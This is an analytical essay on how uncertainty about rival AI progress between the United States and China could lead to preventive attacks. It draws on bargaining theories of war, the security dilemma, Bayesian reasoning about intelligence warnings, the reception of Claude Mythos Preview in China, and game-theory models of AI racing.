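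Signs of DeepSeek's progress were public well before it released R1. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had spent heavily on two data centres, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many chips at the time. The fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed its growing stock of chips in interviews in 2023. DeepSeek previewed R1 in November 2024, and in December it published V3, a strong model, with a detailed technical report.

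Each sign had a less worrying explanation. A hedge fund might want thousands of chips to predict share prices, and Liang spoke of finding a way to describe the entire financial market. An analyst watching China's big technology companies would have had little reason to read his interviews. An analyst also couldn't have told from the chips how much DeepSeek's engineers would get out of them. The company's papers were a better guide, which is why R1 surprised AI researchers less than officials.

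DeepSeek was an unusually open company, which should have made its progress easier to anticipate, but R1 still surprised Washington. A laboratory that published nothing would be harder to follow. R1 only roughly matched o1, though, so the surprise changed American opinion about China's position far more than it changed the balance of power.

### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from about three months to about eight. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) compared the best closed models with those that anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese. In December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from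 the Chinese company Moonshot, was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

These figures come from different tests of different models, and cybersecurity is only one skill, so they do not show that China made up five months between April and December. In May 2025 Recorded Future, a security company, had already put China's lag at three to six months.

All of the estimates also compare released models, so they depend on how long each side waits before releasing. Suppose American laboratories release models three months before Chinese laboratories release comparable ones. If the American laboratories keep a new model private for six months and the Chinese laboratories for only one, the real American lead is eight months. If the delays are reversed, China is two months ahead, but the public evidence would look the same.

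### How much should an alarm change a government's mind?

Suppose an American agency believes there is a 5% chance that China has begun a secret sprint in AI research. Its warning system raises an alarm in 80% of real sprints, but also in 10% of cases where there is no sprint. In 1,000 such situations, 50 would be real sprints, and 40 of those would set off the alarm. The other 950 would produce 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would come from real sprints, so a single alarm should raise the agency's estimate from 5% to about 30%.

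A second, independent alarm would follow in 32 of the 40 real cases but in only nine or ten of the 95 false ones, so it would raise the chance of a sprint to 77%. If the system raises no alarm at all, the chance falls to about 1%, because only 10 of the 865 situations without an alarm would be sprints. But silence is reassuring only if the system is good at detecting sprints. If China hid its work so well that the system caught only 20% of them, silence would lower the chance only from 5% to 4.5%.

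Two alarms from the same mistaken source are no stronger evidence than one, so the chance stays at 30%. Before the Iraq war, American officials believed that several sources had confirmed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, but the claim depended mainly on one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made it up. Similarly, an allied agency, a newspaper and a research group might all raise the alarm about a rival's AI research after reading the same engineer's boast.

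Partial overlap weakens the evidence nearly as much. If one false alarm made a second 60% likely instead of 10%, two alarms would raise the chance only to 36%. Watching more signs also makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent signs, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, there is a 65% chance that at least one will raise an alarm when nothing is happening.

The result also depends on how likely officials thought a sprint was before the alarm. An official who started at 20% would move to 67% after one alarm, while one who started at 1% would move to only 7.5%. The rates in this example are invented, and no agency could measure the real ones, because it has no record of past AI sprints to test its system against.

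### Why officials ignore true warnings

Officials have good reason to doubt single alarms when most are false, so they will sometimes doubt a true one. Langan Riekhof and Lin add that officials may discount a warning because it comes too early, concerns something that seems unlikely, or arrives while leaders are busy with a more immediate threat. Leaders may also dismiss experts whose warnings do not suit their plans. In Vietnam in early 1968, American analysts saw evidence of a Communist build-up but did not expect a major offensive during the Tet holiday, so its timing and scale surprised them.

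Even the radioactive particles detected in 1949 did not convince everyone at first. According to the Modern War Institute, some senior American officials "did not believe, or did not want to believe" that their country had lost its atomic monopoly, and accepted it only after seeing further intelligence. An official told that a Chinese laboratory had begun an intelligence explosion would probably have much weaker evidence and less time to ask for more.

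## Why would uncertainty lead a state to attack?

A government that weighs losses and risks sensibly could decide to attack on weak evidence of a rival's sprint, even though the losses from an attack and the chance that the sprint may not exist seem like good reasons to wait. Political scientists have found several ways this could happen. They developed these ideas to explain ordinary wars and nuclear programmes, and some apply to AI better than others.

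### Why sensible states should be able to avoid war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when they could agree on the likely result beforehand and avoid the losses of war. Suppose two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it, or can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

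More generally, suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability *p*, and fighting would cause losses of *a* to A and *b* to B, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. Both sides would then rather accept any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* than fight. Such deals exist whenever fighting would cause any losses. An explanation of a war must therefore show what stopped the two sides from reaching a deal or keeping to it. A security dilemma alone is not enough, because frightened states can still bargain.

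Fearon finds two convincing explanations for war. States have secrets that they have reason to lie about, and they make promises that they cannot be trusted to keep. He also considers prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but doubts that they explain many wars. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really about trust, since two states could draw lots for a throne if each believed that the loser would accept the result. The same argument may apply to a decisive strategic advantage, which seems indivisible because only one state can have it.

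### Secrets and bluffs

If both people in the $100 example feel certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, so no split can satisfy them both. Two rational governments with the same information should agree on the odds, so Fearon attributes such disagreements to information that only one side has. The governments could share what they know, but each also wants a good deal and so has a reason to exaggerate or hide its strength.

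In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because Germany's leaders expected Russia to bluff. Ten years earlier, Russian leaders had been almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese knew more about both armies, but the Russians would not have believed Japan's claims about its strength, and revealing the Japanese war plan to them would have ruined it.

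A state with a hidden lead in AI would have the same difficulty as Japan. It might win concessions by proving its lead, but the proof could reveal a training method that its rival would copy, or a weakness in the rival's networks that the rival would repair. Actions are more believable than words when a bluffing government would hesitate to take them. Mobilising an army is good evidence of resolve for this reason, but it also makes war more likely.

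*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Analysts can therefore use the theory to identify dangerous situations, but not to predict which will end in war.

### Fear of a weaker future

Powell shows that a large, fast shift in power can cause war even if neither side has any secrets. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. Each has an even chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 40 to each. Both know that the rising state's chance of winning will soon increase to 80%. War would then be worth 64 to the rising state, which would accept no less in negotiations, so the declining state would get at most 36, less than the 40 it can expect from attacking now.

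The rising state would promise the declining state 45 to prevent the war, but because of the commitment problem, the declining state can't rely on that promise. If the rising state's chance of winning were going to rise only to 70%, the declining state could expect 44 later and would prefer to wait.

In this model, states that care enough about the future go to war if Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, where Δ is the change in the odds of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the odds must shift by more than 25 percentage points. If it destroys half, they must shift by more than 100 points, which is impossible. In this simple model, an AI lead could justify a war that leaders expected to be short and limited, but no lead could justify an all-out nuclear war.

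A declining state may attack even if it does not expect an invasion. Fearon writes that it attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. In his view, the United States fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991 to stop Iraq from gaining power over the world's oil supply, not to prevent an invasion of America. Similarly, Chinese leaders might consider attacking American AI projects because they expected to lose every later dispute over trade or Taiwan.

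Powell also explains pre-emptive attacks as a response to a shift in power, because a state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, no peaceful deal is safe once striking first, rather than second, raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes a war by itself. Europe's leaders believed in 1914 that striking first gave an advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before then. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages make other disputes harder to settle.

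### When a state can hide its preparations

In Powell's example, the shift in power happens whatever either state does, as when one economy outgrows another. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large, fast shifts come from military investments, which governments choose to make. A rival that could see the investment would threaten to attack, and the threat would deter the investment. But if a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rival finds out. A rival that knows this may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

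Whether a state attacks can depend heavily on what it can see of its rival's AI project. Suppose the watching state would lose 40 units of value by losing an AI race and 20 by attacking, and that an attack would certainly stop the rival's project. If the state waits, its expected loss is 40 multiplied by the chance that the rival is sprinting. Attacking has the lower expected loss once that chance exceeds 20/40, or 50%. In the earlier false-alarm example, one alarm raised the chance of a sprint only to about 30%, so this state would wait.

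The chance of a sprint also depends on what the rival expects the watcher to do. Suppose a sprint lowers the rival's payoff by 10, success raises it by 40, and an attack lowers it by 30 whether or not the rival was sprinting. If the watcher sees everything, a sprint always brings an attack and leaves the rival 40 worse off. The rival therefore doesn't sprint, and the watcher has no reason to attack.

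This peace breaks down if the watcher can't see whether its rival is sprinting. A watcher that trusted its rival would never attack, so the rival could safely sprint. But if the rival always sprinted, the watcher would always attack, and the rival would do better to avoid spending resources on a sprint. The only stable outcome is for the rival to sprint half the time and the watcher to attack three quarters of the time, with neither able to predict the other, because then neither can gain by changing its behaviour. On average the watcher loses 20 and the rival 22.5, whereas both would lose nothing if the watcher could see.

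Now suppose the watcher has an alarm that goes off in 80% of cases when the rival sprints and in 10% of cases when it doesn't. The rival then sprints in about 11% of cases. The watcher attacks after 57% of alarms and never attacks without an alarm.

| What the watcher sees | No sprint, no attack | Attack on a real sprint | Attack by mistake | Sprint succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
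| A noisy alarm | 84% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Nothing | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

Real governments don't choose at random, and the percentages depend on the losses assumed, but the example supports Debs and Monteiro's argument that hidden preparations cause both real sprints and mistaken attacks. Half of the attacks in the lower two rows are mistakes because the watcher attacks when its evidence implies a 50% chance of a sprint. If the watcher lost only 10 by attacking, the threshold would fall to 25% and three quarters of attacks would be mistakes. Forms of attack that involve smaller losses for the attacker, such as cyber sabotage, could therefore lead to more mistakes.

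### How the quality of intelligence changes the game

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) studies a state that may be building a bomb and an enemy whose intelligence reports are right more often than not. It finds that an enemy with poor intelligence is eager to attack, while one with very accurate intelligence is cautious, even after a report that the state is building a bomb.

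This happens because the suspected state responds to being watched. A state that expects to be caught will seldom build a bomb, so even a good detection system's alarms are often false. Likewise, in the AI example, if the alarm caught 95% of sprints and gave a false alarm in only 1% of other cases, the rival would sprint about 1% of the time. The watcher would then attack after 45% of alarms, down from 57%.

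In the model by Jelnov and colleagues, a state without a bomb can prove that it has none by opening its facilities, but some governments would rather be attacked than do so. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, Saddam Hussein thought that admitting he had no weapons of mass destruction would weaken him at home and encourage Iran and Israel to attack, and he did not expect foreign troops to reach the heart of Iraq. An AI company might refuse inspection because it fears that inspectors would pass its methods to competitors.

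Such a refusal can lead to an attack on a state that has no bomb. In the model, the enemy's intelligence sometimes correctly reports that there is no bomb, but the enemy attacks anyway because the report might be wrong and the state will not open its facilities. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences*, add that a state without a bomb might want to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad.

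*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) shows how suspicion can build up over time. In its model, a nuclear weapons programme has an early stage and a final stage, and a rival state only occasionally learns which stage the programme has reached. Unless the two sides make a deal, the rival waits until a bomb seems imminent and then attacks. The outcome depends heavily on luck, because the programme may succeed sooner than the rival expects, or the rival may attack a programme that has stalled.

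Suppose that each month an early-stage programme has a 10% chance of reaching the final stage, and a final-stage programme has a 10% chance of producing a bomb. The watcher knows that the programme is in its early stage, and then hears nothing more. A formula from the appendix by Bas and Coe gives a 33% chance that the programme has reached the final stage after five months, and a 50% chance after ten. Unlike in the false-alarm example, the watcher should grow more worried despite the silence, because the programme has had more time to advance and news is equally rare in both stages.

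Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring can encourage states to seek nuclear weapons. This may be because, as they show in related work, a deal to end a weapons programme is possible only if the alternative is a costly conflict. A state with good intelligence on a rival's programme may feel safe enough to wait, and so never offer the deal that would have ended it. They also find that deals are most likely when a programme is either rudimentary or apparently close to success. Late deals are more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal. An AI power might similarly hold out until its systems were advanced enough to frighten its rival.

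### Where AI differs from a bomb

Bas and Coe assume that everyone knows immediately when a state gets the bomb. AI development has no such clear moment, so a state could not tell whether it still had time to stop a rival. In a model by Baliga and Sjöström, which Jelnov and colleagues contrast with their own, some governments will attack a suspected state only if they think it has no weapon yet, because a weapon would deter them. Hinting at a secret superintelligence might protect a state from such a government, but it would invite attack from a government that believed it could still stop the project.

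The size of the shift in power is also unclear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that America's adversaries may doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten their survival. Officials who were 75% sure of each point, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of all three at about 42%. If attacking were half as bad for them as the loss they feared, as in the example above, they would wait.

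The 50% threshold assumes that an attack is certain to stop the project, but an attack might fail. If it has only an 80% chance of working, the threshold rises to 62.5%, and if it has a 50% chance or less, attacking is never worthwhile. Israel's 1981 air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor killed eleven people and destroyed a single large target. A laboratory, by contrast, can keep copies of an AI model in several places, and an attack on a nuclear power could provoke retaliation that does far more harm than 20. These doubts are consistent with *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), which judges the probability of such a war to be low.

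The threat Debs and Monteiro describe works because it deters the government that decides whether to arm, but much of the progress in AI comes from private companies competing with one another. Foreign officials may not distinguish between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo system mastered the board game Go. A state could therefore be attacked over a company's rapid AI progress that its government had neither ordered nor noticed.

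If commercial competition drives the shift in power, Powell's theory fits better than Debs and Monteiro's, because everyone might see the shift coming and still be unable to stop it with a threat. Visibility would help keep the peace only if the leading government were able and willing to slow its companies down.

### What better information can and cannot cure

Better information could prevent most of the mistaken attacks in the example and deter most of the real sprints by making them easier to detect. It could also correct false beliefs about who would win a war, if the side that knew more had a safe way to prove what it knew.

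More information cannot solve Powell's problem, because both sides in his example already know the odds. It can even make war more likely. In the 1930s British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions that they hoped would satisfy him. By August 1939 they had a clearer idea of his aims, and Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's demand for land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Likewise, a government that had waited because it was only 30% sure that a rival was sprinting might attack if it obtained proof.

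A state that learns a rival's present intentions still cannot be sure what the rival will want later. Patell and Guest note that new leaders take office and that people may change their aims as dominance comes within reach. Even if Chinese officials could read every American AI plan in 2026, they would not know what a different president would do with superintelligence in 2030.

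## Can rivals tell defensive AI programmes from offensive ones?

Governments often judge a rival's intentions by the weapons it builds. Forts can stop an invasion but can't attack a neighbour's capital, so they frighten the neighbour less than long-range bombers would. If governments could also tell defensive AI research from offensive research, one that wanted only to protect itself could choose the defensive kind, and its rival would have less reason to worry.

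### The security dilemma in four cases

Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do this could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. When Germany built up its fleet, Britain believed it was meant for use against Britain. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, thinks the British were right about the German fleet but often overlooked how threatening their own was to Germany.

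Jervis argues that the severity of a security dilemma depends largely on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether a rival can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. The first question covers both how much a state must spend to offset each dollar of a rival's attacking forces and whether a state does better to strike first in a crisis. The possible answers to the two questions combine into four cases.

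| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals can't tell the two apart** | Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and crises easily become wars | States still alarm one another, but can afford to react slowly |
| **Rivals can tell the two apart** | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can show that they are peaceful and get warning of an attack | States have little reason for arms races or war |

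Leaders act on what they believe about these questions, and they can be wrong. In 1914 Europe's governments thought that attack had a large advantage, so each hurried to move first. The war soon showed that trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis argues that if the governments had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

Few weapons are purely defensive. Anti-aircraft missiles can be used only once enemy planes arrive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, because they protected its advancing troops. Even so, Jervis thinks observers can often judge whether a weapon is more useful for attack or defence.

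### Where AI research belongs

General-purpose AI research belongs in the top row of the table because a laboratory trains a better model in much the same way whatever its government plans to do with it. A model that can check a domestic power company's software for flaws can also check a foreign one's. Jervis expected states to get some warning of an attack because a rival normally needs time to build offensive weapons. But a state that already has a capable model can switch it from defence to attack without building anything.

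Research with a purely defensive aim can also help a state attack. Jervis notes that a state worried about its missile submarines may study how to hunt submarines to learn what a rival could do to them. The rival then has reason to fear for its own submarines. Likewise, a government that uses AI to test whether hackers could disrupt its nuclear command network will learn things that would help it disrupt another state's.

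It is hard to say whether attack or defence has the advantage. In cybersecurity, an attacker needs to find only one vulnerability, while a defender has to fix them all. But defenders have access to their own code and can search it before attackers do, and a fix protects everyone who installs it. The advantage therefore depends on who has the best model and how quickly people install fixes. A state without access to the best model is likely to conclude that attack has the advantage, at least for now.

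Secure nuclear deterrence belongs in the right-hand column of the table, because Jervis treats it as equivalent to a strong defence, since any attacker would be destroyed in turn. AI that left both sides' nuclear forces safe would belong in the top right. AI that could find hidden submarines, or turn a small lead into a decisive one, would belong in the top left, the most dangerous case. As in 1914, leaders who believed they were in that case would act on that belief even if they were wrong.

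American officials had a similar argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead to survive a Soviet lead in the new weapon, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. A state can wait for better evidence about its rival if it would survive being wrong, but it will be unwilling to wait if it believes the rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

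### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in video software. Automated tests had run that line five million times without detecting the flaw.

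Anthropic gave eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to the model, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. The stated purpose was defensive, to let them repair their systems before others had models with similar abilities.

The same announcement gave Chinese readers cause for concern. Anthropic argued that the new capabilities made it more important for America and friendly countries to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. It also said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with American officials.

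Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw and writing an "exploit", the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploits, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval from three to thirteen months. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found an improvement over earlier models. In one of its simulated attacks, Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

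The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations reported and found 142% more in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But these organisations were probably spending much more on looking for flaws, so earlier models might have found many of the same ones. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

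The clearest improvement was therefore in the skill that matters more to attackers. That makes the model look somewhat offensive by Jervis's standard, though defenders also use exploits to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. The improvement is little evidence of Anthropic's intentions. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports the company as saying that some of the model's hacking abilities emerged from general improvements, not deliberate training, so a laboratory that only wanted a model that was better at programming might have built the same thing.

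### How China read it

Anthropic does not officially offer its models in China, and Chinese companies were not part of Project Glasswing. ChinaTalk translated various early Chinese reactions and found that few observers loudly doubted what the company had said about the model. GeekPark, a technology outlet, defended the restricted release, and an anonymous security researcher also thought it sensible to let large companies test their defences first.

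Other commentators saw a business strategy. The influencer account Cyber Zen Heart accepted that the safety concerns were partly genuine but noted that Anthropic had also set a new top price for its models. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic collecting "protection money" from companies that shared its values.

Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC saw a threat to national security. Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies run much of the software in which the model had found flaws, but members of Project Glasswing could learn about the flaws and repair them first. This fear was partly justified. The three flaws that Anthropic described in its announcement were in free software, and Chinese users could install the repairs that the maintainers had already made. But for many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which can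 later prove what the company knew without revealing it now. This is a sensible way to keep flaws from criminals, but a Chinese bank could not tell whether its own systems were at risk, or whether an American intelligence agency already knew how to enter them.

Later events made the defensive explanation harder to believe. At a private meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to the model, but the company refused, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which cites the *New York Times*. The request alarmed White House officials, and American officials said Beijing had almost certainly approved it. They had no obvious way to tell its purpose, since China would want the model whether it planned to repair its own software or attack America's.

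On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its letter warned that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia might use them, as Kim (2026) reports in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Days earlier, the White House had ordered Anthropic to cut off the South Korean company SK Telecom over its alleged ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*.

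The department lifted the ban within three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. If the reports are right, a model that Anthropic introduced for defence was also being used against foreign targets within three months. Yet at the time Anthropic was fighting the Department of War in court, which had labelled it a risk to national security. An analyst in Beijing could find evidence that the company both served and resisted the American state.

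Chinese organisations prepared for the worse possibility. By late June, security companies and leading universities were reworking their offensive and defensive capabilities, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described China as publicly supporting open AI while privately fearing the model. In September, China's minister of state security named Mythos as a cyber risk but did not allege that anyone had used it against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

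According to Patell and Guest, the Chinese military saw AlphaGo as an instrument of the American state, even though it could only play Go and its developers worked in London. The military is therefore unlikely to see a company's model that can break into computers as an ordinary commercial product.

### Why secrecy makes the dilemma worse

A laboratory might restrict access to a model because the model is dangerous, because thieves want it, or because the army plans to surprise an enemy with it. Outsiders would see much the same thing in each case: no public version, a short list of approved users and strict rules for staff. If all three motives lead to the same secrecy, the secrecy is not evidence for one motive over the others, and it gives a suspicious analyst no reason to become less suspicious.

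Secrecy is a poor guide to whether an AI programme is offensive, because a company has commercial and safety reasons for it that a missile unit does not. An analyst who reasons from military experience may still favour the most alarming explanation, because weapons that depend on surprise are, as Jervis observes, almost always offensive. Anthropic's public announcement was some evidence against a planned surprise, since an army would be unlikely to advertise one, but it could not show who would use the model later, or for what.

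Secrecy on one side can also produce secrecy on the other. Founder Park predicted that once companies stopped selling their best models, competitors would find it harder to learn how those models worked, and companies would become more secretive to prevent leaks. By July, Chinese officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to China's own models (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*). If China restricts them, American analysts will lose some of the released models they use to estimate how far behind China is. They might then suspect China of secretly speeding up its AI research when China, like the United States, only wanted to prevent theft.

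### Would states race anyway?

Two recent game-theory papers examine when states would choose caution over speed. In RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military work. Each country chooses either a cautious pace or a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one succeeds. The winner gains *A*, the other gains a smaller amount *B*, and both suffer a loss *c* if either rushed. If only one country is cautious, it wins with probability *x*, which is less than half.

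Suppose winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a cautious country has a 20% chance of beating a faster one. The table shows one country's average result.

| Loss if either rushes | Both cautious | Only the rival rushes | Only this country rushes | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 26 | 74 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 6 | 54 | 30 |

With a loss of 10, each country does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and end up with 50 instead of 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever *c* is less than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 24 in this example. Perfect knowledge of the rival's programme would not help, because rushing is better even if the rival is certain to be cautious.

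With a loss of 30, a country should be cautious if its rival is, but it should still rush if its rival rushes. If it doesn't know which the rival will do, it should rush when it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the rival will. With a loss of 100, that threshold rises to 76%. A moderate fear of disaster is therefore not enough to keep both countries cautious if they can't tell a cautious programme from a rushed one.

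Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, in any of which AGI could arrive. Cooperation becomes easier if AGI is likely to take a long time and caution brings large benefits in the meantime, or if countries can punish a rival for rushing, though they would first have to detect it. The study also assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and that companies follow their government's choice of pace. Neither is a safe assumption about the United States and China.

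*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. In its model, a leading state and a lagging one each choose to race or pause. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both, while a winner that paused causes none. The outcomes fall into four "worlds" and also depend on the size of the lead, the advantage of winning, and how uncertain the route to superintelligence is.

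If the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, the paper's formulas give three of the four worlds. Both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Both pause if they think it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad. In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause too.

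The fourth world arises only when one state has a large lead. If the leader would win nine times out of ten when both states made the same choice, it would pause, whatever its rival did, once catastrophe was about as bad as victory was good. The laggard would keep racing until catastrophe was about 3.7 times as bad as victory was good, because racing was its best chance of catching up.

The 15% figure is an assumption based partly on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but most of their evidence is Western and some is out of date, such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

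The model assumes that both states know who is ahead. Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about this would make a moratorium more stable. That seems to conflict with the idea that hidden progress is dangerous, but neither paper gives a state the option of attacking its rival, and uncertainty could discourage a state from racing while still tempting it to attack.

### What other behaviour reveals

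States can learn about a rival's motives from what it does with its technology. Jervis notes that governments worry more about projects that make sense only for war, such as a railway with no commercial value. If a country used AI to find software flaws and reported them, it would give up chances to exploit them, which would be some evidence of a defensive aim. But outsiders can't count the flaws it keeps secret.

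A government can also ask whether a rival wants more than defence requires. At a naval conference in 1930, Japan's spokesman said the United States seemed to want to keep the ability to attack, because it was holding Japan to 60% of American strength in heavy cruisers instead of 70%. Chinese officials could say the same of American calls for a "decisive lead", since repairing American software does not require China to stay behind. Jervis warns that such inferences are often wrong, because states underestimate how threatening they look to others. An American who thinks of a lead as protection may not see why it alarms China.

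China's behaviour does not look like an all-out race to superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that it may care more about spreading AI through its economy, while the United States concentrates on the most advanced models. Lohn observes that China had not bought the American chips it was allowed to buy, which also suggests it is not racing. Chinese developers also tend to release strong models for anyone to download, which seems inconsistent with trying to build a secret lead.

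Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A country that is behind also has less to lose by sharing its models, and can gain users and influence by doing so. China's openness is therefore better evidence of what it wants while it is behind the United States than of what it would do if it were ahead.

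## What happens in a crisis over runaway self-improvement?

In a crisis over runaway self-improvement, a government might have only weeks or days to decide whether one report about one laboratory justified an attack. In calmer times, it can take years to judge a rival's motives from its chip purchases, published models and official speeches. No states have faced such a crisis yet, so the evidence comes from older confrontations, game theory and exercises in which people play the governments.

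### How the crisis could unfold

Suppose an American agency intercepts a message in which an engineer at a Chinese laboratory writes that its newest model has "closed the loop". The engineer may mean that the model now improves its successors without human help, or only that two pieces of testing software finally work together. The laboratory has also cancelled a product launch and tightened its security, which it might do after a breakthrough or a theft.

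Officials in Washington ask for a second source, which will take a month. Meanwhile the laboratory starts copying its model to several other sites, and the Chinese army installs air defences around the largest data centre. A laboratory worried about thieves might make the copies anyway, and a government that had noticed extra American surveillance might well want the air defences. But because of these steps, an attack that would work today may fail in a month.

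That deadline can matter more than the evidence. Suppose American officials see a 60% chance that China is about to win a decisive lead. The United States would lose 40 units of value if China won that lead, and 20 if the United States attacked to prevent it. If an attack will still work in a month, when the officials expect to know the truth, they should wait. They would then attack only if the report proved true, so their average loss would be 12 (60% of 20) instead of 20. But if the copies will make an attack useless by then, waiting means an average loss of 24 (60% of 40), and attacking now looks better, even though the evidence about the project is the same.

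The Cuban missile crisis had a similar deadline. In October 1962 some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet missiles before they were ready to fire. The air force could not promise to destroy them all, which was one reason Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. He had nearly a week to debate the choice in secret, and later said that a decision in the first twenty-four hours would probably have been less prudent. Even after that week, American officials did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

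China would also have reason to fear an attack. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Crazy Proposal", 2026) reported in September that an American expert had recommended military strikes on Chinese data centres to prevent a breakthrough to superintelligence. Although this was one expert's opinion and not American policy, a Chinese officer who had read about it would probably be more alarmed if American bombers then arrived in Japan.

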